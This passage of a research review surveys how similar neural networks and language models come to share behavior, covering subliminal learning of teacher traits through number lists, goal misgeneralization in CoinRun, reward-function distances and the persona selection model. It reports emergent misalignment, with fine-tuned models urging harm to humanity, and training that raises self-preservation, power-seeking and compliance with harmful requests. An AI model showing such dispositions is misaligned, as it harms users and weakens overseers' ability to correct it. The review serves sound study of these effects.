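| Handwritten characters | 88.9% | 82.0% |
| Colored, textured shapes | 76.7% | 68.5% |
| Photographs of real objects | 67.6% | 72.6% |

All eight combinations scored at least 97 percent on new objects of the familiar kind. Changing the architecture moved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds by 5 to 14 points, but not always in the same direction. Changing the fine-tuning data moved it by as much as 21 points for ResNet-50 and 29 for ViT-B/16. Without pretraining, neither architecture did better than chance on new squiggles, even after training on squiggles.

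The figures are medians over five fine-tuning seeds, and some seeds differed greatly from the median. Most seeds of the ViT-B/16 trained on squiggles reached nearly 100 percent on all the unfamiliar objects, but one of the five did much worse. So did two of the five seeds of the ResNet-50 trained on handwritten characters. These two combinations generalized best, so even a well-chosen architecture and dataset did not guarantee good generalization.

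Larger models do not necessarily give more repeatable results. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. Some of this variation comes from the limited number of test sentences. Without it, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08 points. All of these tests used kinds of sentences that were familiar from training, where copies of a model usually differ least.

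### Low-loss paths between models

When two models have the same architecture, researchers can blend their weights. If θ_A and θ_B are the two lists of weights, a blend is

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

where α runs from 0 to 1. Two models have a low-loss path between them if every blend does about as well on familiar data as the models themselves. Otherwise there is a barrier. If both models have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway blend has a loss of 0.6, the barrier at that point is 0.2.

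Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, blended pairs of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models and measured the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between them. The models fell into two groups, with barriers low within each group and high between the two. The smaller group had 12 models.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
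| Accuracy on familiar sentences | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on misleading shared words | 30.1% | 9.6% |

None of the 12 models scored above about 16 percent on the misleading pairs. Barriers measured on the training data were also strongly related to accuracy on these pairs, so the measure separates models that look alike on familiar inputs without needing new ones. On a different task, Juneja and colleagues found that models near the center of a group stayed there as fine-tuning continued, so a model's strategy may be identifiable before training ends.

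*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes grouping the models by barriers as essentially equivalent to grouping them by their accuracy on misleading pairs. The match appears looser than that, because accuracy in the larger group had a standard deviation of 11 points, so some of its models probably did as badly as those in the smaller group.

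The pattern was also weaker when Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognize duplicate questions. The two groups scored 0.436 and 0.424 on misleading questions, and barriers were more closely related to performance on familiar questions. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, did not form clear groups. The simple distance between two models' weights also predicted behavior well, so the barrier itself may not be what matters.

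In theory, two networks can be joined by a low-loss path and still behave differently on new inputs. The two small networks A and B have weights of 0 and 5 on x₂, which is always 0 in training, so the weight has no effect there. Every blend of A and B therefore fits the training data perfectly, and there is no barrier between them, but they give different outputs on (1, 1).

A barrier doesn't prove that two models behave differently, either. A network that multiplies its input by 1 twice computes the same function as one that multiplies it by −1 twice, but averaging their weights gives a network that multiplies by 0 twice and always outputs 0. A barrier can also appear because two networks have equivalent neurons in a different order. Juneja and colleagues checked for this and found no reordering that would explain the barriers between their models.

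### Subliminal learning

Shared starting weights can also affect how a model responds to further training. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from data that appear to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Give a teacher model a trait, for example with a system prompt to love cats.
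2. Collect the teacher's responses to unrelated requests.
3. Fine-tune a student model on those requests and responses.
4. Ask the student about the trait.

According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the unrelated request can be to continue a list of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The student never sees the teacher's system prompt, and the numbers never mention cats. When someone then asks the student for its favorite animal, it may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and in later experiments it also appeared in smaller open-weight models.

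In the early experiments, traits passed between copies of the same model but not between models with independent starting weights. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument that seemed to explain this.

### The argument from shared starting weights

Let θ₀ be the starting weights that the teacher and student share. Let L be a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent, which changes its weights by

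d = −η_T ∇L(θ₀)

Here ∇L(θ₀) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η_T is the size of the teacher's step.

The student now learns to imitate the teacher's output on an unrelated input. Let J record how much each number in that output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd. A small step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

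s = η_S JᵀJd

where η_S is the size of the student's step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply s and d weight by weight and add up the results:

s·d = η_S‖Jd‖²

This is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. The student's loss on the trait changes by about

∇L(θ₀)·s = −(η_S/η_T)‖Jd‖²

which can't be positive. Imitating the teacher on an unrelated input therefore strengthens the trait in the student or, at worst, leaves it unchanged.

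Shared starting weights matter because the same J appears in both the output difference and the student's step. Suppose a network computes a hidden unit wx, an answer 2wx and an extra output 3wx, and training changes only w. Teacher and student both start with w = 1. Training on the answer raises the teacher's w to 1.1, so its extra output becomes 3.3x. A student that learns to match this extra output also ends up with w = 1.1, so its answer becomes 2.2x, like the teacher's.

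Another student has different starting weights, so its extra output is −3wx. It can match the teacher's extra output of 3.3x only if w becomes −1.1. Its answer is then −2.2x, so it has learned the opposite of what the teacher learned.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of the argument for networks that classify handwritten digits. The teacher learns the digits but receives no training on its extra outputs. The student then learns to match only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student classifies digits better than chance, even though its training includes no digit images or labels.

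In this analysis, a small number of extra outputs limits how much the student can learn. Random noise works better than structured images because it activates more of the network. The guarantee is exact only for a single small step. Over many steps, other terms appear that can help or hurt.

The argument shows that shared starting weights are enough for transfer under certain conditions. It doesn't show that transfer is impossible without them.

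### Transfer between models with different starting weights

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested which parts of a shared origin matter. They used Pythia models with 160 million parameters and OLMo models with about a billion. They fine-tuned teachers to name a particular animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated. Control students learned from numbers the original model had generated before this fine-tuning.

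For each pairing, Tang and colleagues tried many training settings and counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control. The last column shows those students' median gain over their matched controls.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
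| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia: different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |

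If only chance were at work, more than about 2 to 6 percent of students would rarely beat every control. The percentage in every row is well above that, so transfer doesn't require the same starting weights or the same architecture.

But the effects were usually small when the models differed. The medians cover only the students that beat every control, so the typical gain across all students was probably even smaller. The percentages depend on which settings Tang and colleagues tried and are not estimates of how often transfer happens in ordinary fine-tuning. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. OLMo models showed little such damage.

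Starting weights seem to matter less in OLMo. Models that shared only their starting weights did no better than models that shared neither weights nor data, while sharing only the data helped somewhat. One possible reason is that the OLMo models with different data learned from different collections of text, whereas the Pythia models with a different data order still saw the same text. The larger change in OLMo may have erased most of the benefit of shared starting weights.

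Published information about a model's origin can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that released Pythia models, supposedly trained from different starting weights, had all started from the same ones. They had to train two new models for the comparison, so the row for different starting weights and the same data order is based on very few pretraining runs.

In another experiment, students wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of from its numbers. Every student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did, regardless of what the student and teacher shared. Pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. How much a shared origin matters therefore depends on how the student learns as well as on the two models.

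### Good teachers and good students

Transfer between two models often depends on which one is the teacher, whereas a similarity score is usually the same in both directions. When students were trained on their teachers' probabilities, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. In 13 of 30 pairs of different models, the teacher had more effect than a teacher made from the student's own base model. In five of those 13, the more effective teacher had the weaker preference.

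Tang and colleagues also paired versions of the same Pythia model saved at different points in pretraining. A teacher factor multiplied by a student factor, with a correction for how close together the versions were, accounted for about 95 to 98 percent of the variation in transfer through numbers. For example, suppose version 1 has a teacher factor of 0.8 and a student factor of 0.2, while version 2 has 0.4 and 0.6. Before the correction, transfer from 1 to 2 is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, but transfer from 2 to 1 is only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

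A model's ability to teach and its ability to learn can appear at different times. In the tests that used probabilities, versions from 2,000 steps into pretraining could pass a preference to later versions in all 33 sets of comparisons, but they learned almost nothing from later teachers. To predict transfer, a forecaster would need to know how well each model teaches and how well it learns, and a single similarity score can't measure both.

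### Competing explanations

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the effect to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behavior when added to the model's activity. The researchers calculated one for each trait by subtracting the teacher's average activity under a neutral prompt from its average activity under the trait prompt. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote the numbers used for training prevented nearly all of the transfer, and adding it to a model without the trait prompt caused transfer.

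Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector, and reversing the change along that vector removed more than half of the trait. Across 16 animals, how well a vector worked on the original model predicted how strongly the student acquired the preference, with a correlation of 0.75 in one model. On this account, transfer fails between different models because those models represent the same concept in different directions.

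*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) argues that the signal comes from accidental links in the weights, such as one between owls and the number 87 that is unrelated to their meanings. When Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. The noise should have weakened transfer if transfer depended on meaningful associations.

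The studies disagree on several points:

| | Blank and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the student of a prompted teacher learn a steering vector? | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Does transfer need shared starting weights? | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Does transfer occur when plain gradient descent updates all the weights? | No | Not tested | Yes |

The disagreement about steering vectors may come partly from differences in method. Hadley and Gultepe calculated their cat vector from requests for information about cats, whereas Blank and colleagues used the prompt that gave the teacher its preference. A student could resemble one vector and not the other. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained only a single added vector on the prompted teacher's numbers, and the preference did not transfer reliably. Blank and colleagues ran their main tests of the student's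 vector on different models from Hadley and Gultepe's, so each result could be correct for the models tested.

The disagreement about training methods is easier to settle. Most studies of subliminal learning use LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, and optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight separately. Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning needs both, but Tang and colleagues produced it with neither, though plain gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate. Blank and colleagues may therefore have failed to find it without both because of their settings or models.

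Accidental links also can't easily explain which traits transfer. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much each of 30 traits increased in the student when the teacher had one of them. In 75 percent of 900 cases, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that prefers emerald can raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". Related traits increased more than unrelated ones in all 30 settings, and the groupings were similar across five models. If the links between traits and numbers were purely random, there would be no reason to expect a preference for emerald to transfer as a preference for green.

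Some of the signal may therefore come from associations that many models learn from ordinary text, which could also explain why transfer doesn't require the same starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that part of the signal is in how often each number appears. When they replaced the teachers' lists with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies, students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the preference in Pythia but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Earlier studies of other models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect.

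Zhao and Zhong tested only teacher-student pairs that shared a base model. In such pairs, a forecaster can expect the teacher's data to shift the student's preferences, but the largest shift may be toward a related trait.

### Whether pretraining or fine-tuning matters more

McCoy and colleagues suspected that their copies would have varied even more if each had gone through its own pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by pretraining a larger BERT five times and fine-tuning each version 20 times. For each test, they reported an F statistic, which compares the differences between pretraining runs with the differences between fine-tuning runs. With 20 fine-tuning runs per pretraining run, the share of the variance that comes from pretraining is roughly

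(F − 1) / (F − 1 + 20)

| Test | F | Approximate share from the pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar sentences | 1.7 | 3% |
| Misleading shared words and phrases | 5.0 | 17% |
| Gender stereotypes in interpreting pronouns | 7.9 | 26% |
| Numbers | 12.0 | 36% |
| Antonyms | 15.5 | 42% |
| Spelling errors | 25.1 | 55% |

These shares are rough because they depend on only five pretraining runs, but the fine-tuning seed clearly mattered more than the pretraining seed for misleading words. The two seeds mattered about equally for spelling errors. In Yang and Park's study of 278 pretraining seeds, by contrast, pretraining accounted for 74 percent of the variance.

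The difference probably depends on which stage of training leaves the behavior undetermined. McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuning data rarely showed that shared words can mislead, so chance in fine-tuning had a large influence on whether a model learned to rely on them. Yang and Park's task required a map of cities that the network had to build during pretraining, and another fine-tuning run was unlikely to fix a poor map. Recognizing misspelled words may likewise depend mostly on what a model learned in pretraining.

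The fine-tuning seed explains more of the variance in the larger BERT because fine-tuning is less stable there. With few pretraining runs, one unusual run can also change the result. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) measured gender bias in interpreting pronouns, as D'Amour and colleagues did, but found that pretraining explained most of the variance. One of its pretraining seeds behaved very differently from the others.

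Someone who wants to treat two models as interchangeable because they share a pretrained base can first fine-tune that base five or ten times and measure how much the copies differ on varied inputs. If the copies behave differently, their shared base is little help in predicting what the next one will do.

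## Sharing goals and dispositions

A shared goal would be the most useful similarity to know about, because we can use a goal to predict actions in situations nobody has observed. Suppose two commuters both want to catch the nine o'clock train. If their usual road is closed, we can expect both to look for another route, even if we have never seen either of them do so. Knowing only that both habitually take the usual road would not let us predict this.

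A shared goal is also the hardest similarity to establish. People usually infer a system's goal from its behavior, which is the very thing they want the goal to predict. If G₁ and G₂ are two possible goals, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after someone has watched the system:

P(G₁ | behavior) / P(G₂ | behavior) = [P(behavior | G₁) / P(behavior | G₂)] × [P(G₁) / P(G₂)]

If both goals would have led to the same behavior in every situation so far, the first ratio on the right is 1, and observing that behavior does not change the odds. Like networks A and B, two goals can produce the same behavior throughout training and different behavior elsewhere.

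### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, so "reach the coin" and "go right" called for the same actions in every level.

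The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened consistently across training seeds. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

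Counting coins can hide an agent's failure to learn the goal, because an agent that simply runs right will hit some of them by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50 percent. This small difference may reflect better survival rather than a partly learned goal, since the trained agent kept moving right past coins it could have collected.

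A little variety in where the coin appeared during training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of each training level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere in the test levels. More variety was needed when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

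The agents' choices could also be impossible to guess from their training. In another maze, the training target was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers offered a yellow gem and a red line instead, the agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following color rather than shape. In a third game, agents earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, but when keys outnumbered chests, the agents often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

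Even "go right" is a guess about the CoinRun agent's goal, because the agent might have been heading for the wall. Further tests supported "go right" for the actor, the part of the agent that chooses actions. But the critic, the part that estimates future reward, had learned a different proxy for the coin. An agent may therefore not have a single goal that another agent could share.

Two agents trained only on the original levels would probably act alike when the coin is in a new place, because this training produces the same mistake with every seed. An agent that saw randomly placed coins in 2 percent of its training levels could do equally well on ordinary levels but act quite differently when the coin is moved. In this case, similar training data are better evidence of a shared goal than equal success on ordinary levels.

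### Comparing goals that someone has written down

Researchers can compare two goals without training or watching an agent if both are written as reward functions. A reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step in which an agent takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′. The agent tries to maximize the total reward, with each reward multiplied by γ for every step that comes before it.

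Very different reward functions can lead to the same optimal behavior. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number makes no difference to which plan is best, and neither does adding the same amount to every step of a task that never ends. A less obvious change is potential shaping, which gives each state a number Φ(s) and adds this to the reward for each step:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, suppose a corridor has a start, a middle and an exit, and an agent earns 10 for reaching the exit. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 1 at the start, 3 in the middle and 0 at the exit.

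| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start | 0 | −0.1 |
| Start to middle | 0 | 1.7 |
| Middle to exit | 10 | 7 |

Under the original rewards, walking straight to the exit is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and waiting one step first is worth 8.1. Under the shaped rewards, the same plans are worth 1.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 8 and 7.1. Shaping lowers the value of each plan by 1, the value of Φ at the start, because the other Φ terms cancel. This happens on any path, so the same plans would still be best under both reward functions if someone rebuilt the corridor.

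A useful distance between reward functions should ignore such differences. The best-known one is EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced. It first replaces each reward function with a standard version:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. The first two terms in the brackets are a potential shaping term in which Φ(s) is the average reward for a step from s, and the third is a constant. Reward functions that differ only by shaping end up with the same standard version. If ρ is the correlation between two standard versions over many steps, the EPIC distance is

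√((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation does not depend on scale or constant shifts, so the distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exact opposites. A correlation of 0.92 gives a distance of 0.2.

If the EPIC distance between two reward functions is small enough, the best plan for one is guaranteed to score nearly as well as possible under the other. The calculation doesn't use the environment's rules, so the distance stays the same when they change. In experiments, the EPIC distance between a learned reward function and the true one predicted how well agents trained on the learned one would do, even in environments that weren't used to learn it.

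That independence from the environment is also a weakness. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions on steps unlike their training data, where their values may be wrong. Some of these steps may be impossible. Suppose two reward functions both give 100 and −100 to two impossible steps, but one gives 1 and −1 to the two possible steps and the other gives −1 and 1. Leaving aside the shaping correction, their correlation is 0.9998 and their EPIC distance is 0.01, although agents following them would always make opposite choices. CKA fails similarly when a few high-variance directions dominate the score.

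*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's kind is sound, so a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst possible results. This is compatible with EPIC's own guarantee, because EPIC's bound on the loss grows with the size of all the rewards, including those for impossible steps.

STARC distances avoid the problem by using the environment's rules. They remove differences in shaping, scale, and how a reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes. If an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability, a reward of 10 for one and 0 for the other averages the same as 5 for each. A small STARC distance guarantees a small loss, but only in the environment used to compute it. If the first outcome's probability rises to 90 percent, the average rewards become 9 and 5, and the two reward functions may no longer favor the same action.

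Both kinds of distance depend on which situations the comparison includes. On the original CoinRun levels, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the right end are identical, so their distance is 0. Someone has to think of moving the coin to find the difference.

These methods also need an explicit reward function, and we don't have one for whatever a trained language model pursues. Its developers may have the reward function they used in training, but the model may pursue something else, just as the CoinRun agents ran past the coin even though it was their only source of reward. Inferring a reward function from the model's behavior leads back to the original difficulty, because many reward functions would explain the same behavior.

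### How narrow training spreads

Researchers who study language models therefore mostly measure propensities, such as how often a model flatters its users. Propensities are easier to measure than goals, but they support weaker predictions, because a tendency seen on one set of prompts may not appear on another.

Fine-tuning can also change propensities in unexpected ways. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including calls to eradicate humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers to 27 percent of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on either medical or sports data, and 35 percent after fine-tuning on financial data.

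The effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior outside the subject of the training data. They reported the change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20 to 60 percent counts as 0.5. Each model's average fell between 0.565, for Ministral-3-14B, and 0.001, for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost general ability, which may explain part of its score. Qwen's result may reflect its unusual architecture, much of which the fine-tuning method left unchanged.

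Two models can be equally misaligned overall but misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models; within each pair, both models gave the same share of misaligned answers to a standard set of eight questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight measured behaviors, most often deception.

Some researchers question how robust emergent misalignment is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt in which only two of 12 open-weight models became misaligned consistently across seeds.

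Where the effect does occur, it can spread in a fairly regular way. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, then tested them on others. On the probit scale, the rate of such answers on a new subject was nearly linear in the rate on the training subject, much as in the studies of accuracy before and after a shift. The lines were similar enough across models to predict the rates for a model left out of the fit. The median share of variation explained was 94 percent for sycophancy and 67 percent for unsafe answers.

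Changing the learning rate or training for longer mostly moved a model along the line, but changing which layers were trained could alter the line's slope. For the spread of unsafe answers from medical to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Two models that give unsafe medical advice equally often may therefore differ in how often they give unsafe advice on other subjects if their developers trained different layers.

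### Predicting side effects across 24 traits

These studies each follow one kind of behavior from subject to subject. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) examines how a change in one trait affects others. Its 24 traits include narcissism, cooperation, power-seeking, self-preservation and claiming to be sentient. The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, the base model it comes from, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

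The researchers tried to strengthen each trait in four ways:

- A system prompt told the model to show the trait.
- In-context learning put eight examples of the trait in the prompt.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on 50 responses that showed the trait.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded responses in which a judge found the trait.

Not every method works with every model, since a base model has no system prompt. This left 240 combinations of trait, method and model. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of them from the analysis because the target trait barely changed.

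Another language model scored the responses from 0 to 100 for each trait, on at least 100 test questions. Before the experiment, the researchers removed or rewrote questions whose answers also gave strong evidence about unintended traits.

Spillover is the change in one trait, B, when the researchers elicit another trait, A:

S(A → B) = z_B(after eliciting A) − z_B(before)

To get z_B, they convert each score s to a fraction q = (s + 0.5)/101, take log(q/(1 − q)), average the results over the questions and divide by the standard deviation of trait B. The logarithm gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale, so a rise from 95 to 99 counts about eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 54. If every score for B rises from 20 to 60 and the standard deviation is 2, the spillover is (0.40 + 1.37)/2, or about 0.88.

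Across successful runs, the average spillover into other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the target trait. But some effects were large and unwelcome. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 on average, and fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84.

Hunter and colleagues then compared ways of predicting the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured spillover.

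| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning for the same trait on the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompts for the same trait on the same model | 0.58 |
| Drift on the same model | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data with no target trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between the same traits in people | 0.32 |
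| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of B on A | 0.18 |

In-context learning is missing because its results depended on the model. It predicted fine-tuning well on the base model (0.67) but poorly on the instruction-tuned Qwen (0.16).

Drift is the change that tends to happen whichever trait researchers train for. To predict how training for narcissism will affect risk-taking, the drift method averages the changes in risk-taking after training for each of the other traits. The method uses no information about narcissism, yet it predicted spillover as well as system prompts did.

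Much of Qwen3.5-9B's drift seems to undo its earlier training. Across the 24 traits, its drift had a correlation of 0.88 with how its base model differs from it. It tended to claim sentience more, refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user. Fine-tuning on data with no target trait moved it in the same directions, but less far. In an earlier version of the experiment, fine-tuning for each of 24 traits shifted a model's activity partly in one shared direction, which made up about half the length of each shift.

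The correlation of 0.71 is good evidence that similar training has similar side effects on different models, but it doesn't show how much of the similarity comes from the models themselves. All three learned from the same 50 responses for each trait, and a response that demonstrates one trait also contains hints of others. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the data from those of the model. In a related test, a Llama model trained on another model's ordinary responses tended to take on that model's traits, although the effect was strong for only two of the three models that wrote responses. Two of the three models in the main study are also closely related, and each result comes from a single seed.

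Correlations between human traits poorly predicted how training affected some traits in models. Cooperation training made models less agreeable and less caring toward users, the opposite of what human correlations would suggest. Effects between traits were also asymmetric. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. A table of correlations can't show this asymmetry because it has only one number for each pair of traits.

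### The persona selection model

One explanation of these side effects is that training changes a model's character as a whole. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that language models learn during pretraining to imitate many characters, or personas, based on the people, fictional figures and AI systems in the text. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character that users talk to. On this view, the way to predict what an AI assistant will do is to ask what this character would do.

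Marks and colleagues describe the selection as updating on evidence. Each training example has an input x and an output y. Characters who would be likely to answer x with y become more probable, and the rest become less probable:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

In an invented example, a helpful programmer writes unrequested insecure code 1 percent of the time, a careless one 30 percent and a malicious one 50 percent.

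| Character | Before training | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 97% | 47% | 2% |
| Careless | 2% | 29% | 41% |
| Malicious | 1% | 24% | 57% |

If training on insecure code teaches a language model to act like a malicious character, the model should also give harmful answers about other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect should disappear if users in the training data ask for insecure code, because a helpful programmer would then write it too. Experiments have confirmed this. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and stated that the United States had 38 states.

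Studies of models' internal activity also give some support. OpenAI found a pattern of activity linked to a misaligned persona, and could make a model less aligned by raising that activity or more aligned by lowering it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions associated with particular traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished assistant.

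If the persona selection model is right, two assistants whose weights have nothing in common could still share dispositions, because both learned their characters from similar text. The spillover study partly supports this. The 19 traits that map most directly onto human psychology fell into three groups that were nearly the same in all three models. One group combined narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking and claims of superintelligence. System prompts, which change no weights, also had side effects similar to those of fine-tuning.

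Drift fits less well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests that later training ties a model only loosely to its Assistant persona, which could explain why almost any fine-tuning moves it back toward the base model. But because this drift occurs with almost any training data, it can't depend much on which character the data suggest.

### Why the training method matters

The strong form of the persona selection model implies that the training method should make little difference. If a model becomes narcissistic by turning into a narcissistic character, it should acquire that character's other traits however it was trained. But when Hunter and colleagues trained the same model for the same traits with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, the side effects of the two methods had a correlation of only 0.42. When they used the same method on different models, the correlation was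 0.71 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.63 for reinforcement learning, so knowing the method was more useful for predicting side effects than knowing the model. They conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but far from a complete account.

A defender of the theory could answer that the two methods select different narcissistic characters. Supervised fine-tuning copies a fixed set of responses, while reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of the model's own responses the judge rates highly. This answer would save the theory but make it less useful, because a forecaster would need to know in advance which kind of narcissist each method will produce.

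Marks and colleagues never endorsed the strong form. They say the persona selection model may not fully explain an assistant's behavior, and that training leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation's context narrows further. *A Case for Model Persona Research* also supports a modest form, describing the assistant as a recombination of existing personas "to a first approximation".

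A more basic objection is that the theory could have explained the opposite results. In the online discussion of *The Persona Selection Model*, one critic argued that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. If emergent misalignment had never appeared, supporters could have said that the model had become a careless programmer. In the invented example, swapping the 30 and 50 percent figures leaves the malicious character at 15 percent after two examples and the careless one at 83 percent. The critic wanted the theory to make surprising predictions in advance.

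The reply was that the training examples didn't look like ordinary carelessness. About a sixth of them gave every user full access to a file for no reason. The theory also requires only that malice become more likely than before, even if it isn't the most likely explanation, and its probability rises from 1 to 15 percent even in the swapped example. With more examples, though, that probability would fall again as the careless character became dominant, so this part of the reply depends on how malicious the code looks. The critic accepted that the bird names are harder to explain away.

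Hunter and colleagues' study includes something close to the test the critic asked for. Claude Opus 5.5 forecast spillover without seeing any results, using a different theory each time. One was the persona selection model, in which training moves the assistant's persona along a few directions learned in pretraining. No theory did clearly better than letting Claude use its own judgment, though the persona selection model may still be true.

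Marks and colleagues also describe evidence against the view that training only selects characters. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model prefers and one it avoids. The model gave an 88 percent chance to the result that led to the preferred task and 1 percent to the other. Its base model typically gave the two results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text outside the Assistant's own turns. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of later training could create more behavior that doesn't come from any character, although they saw no sign of this during 2025.

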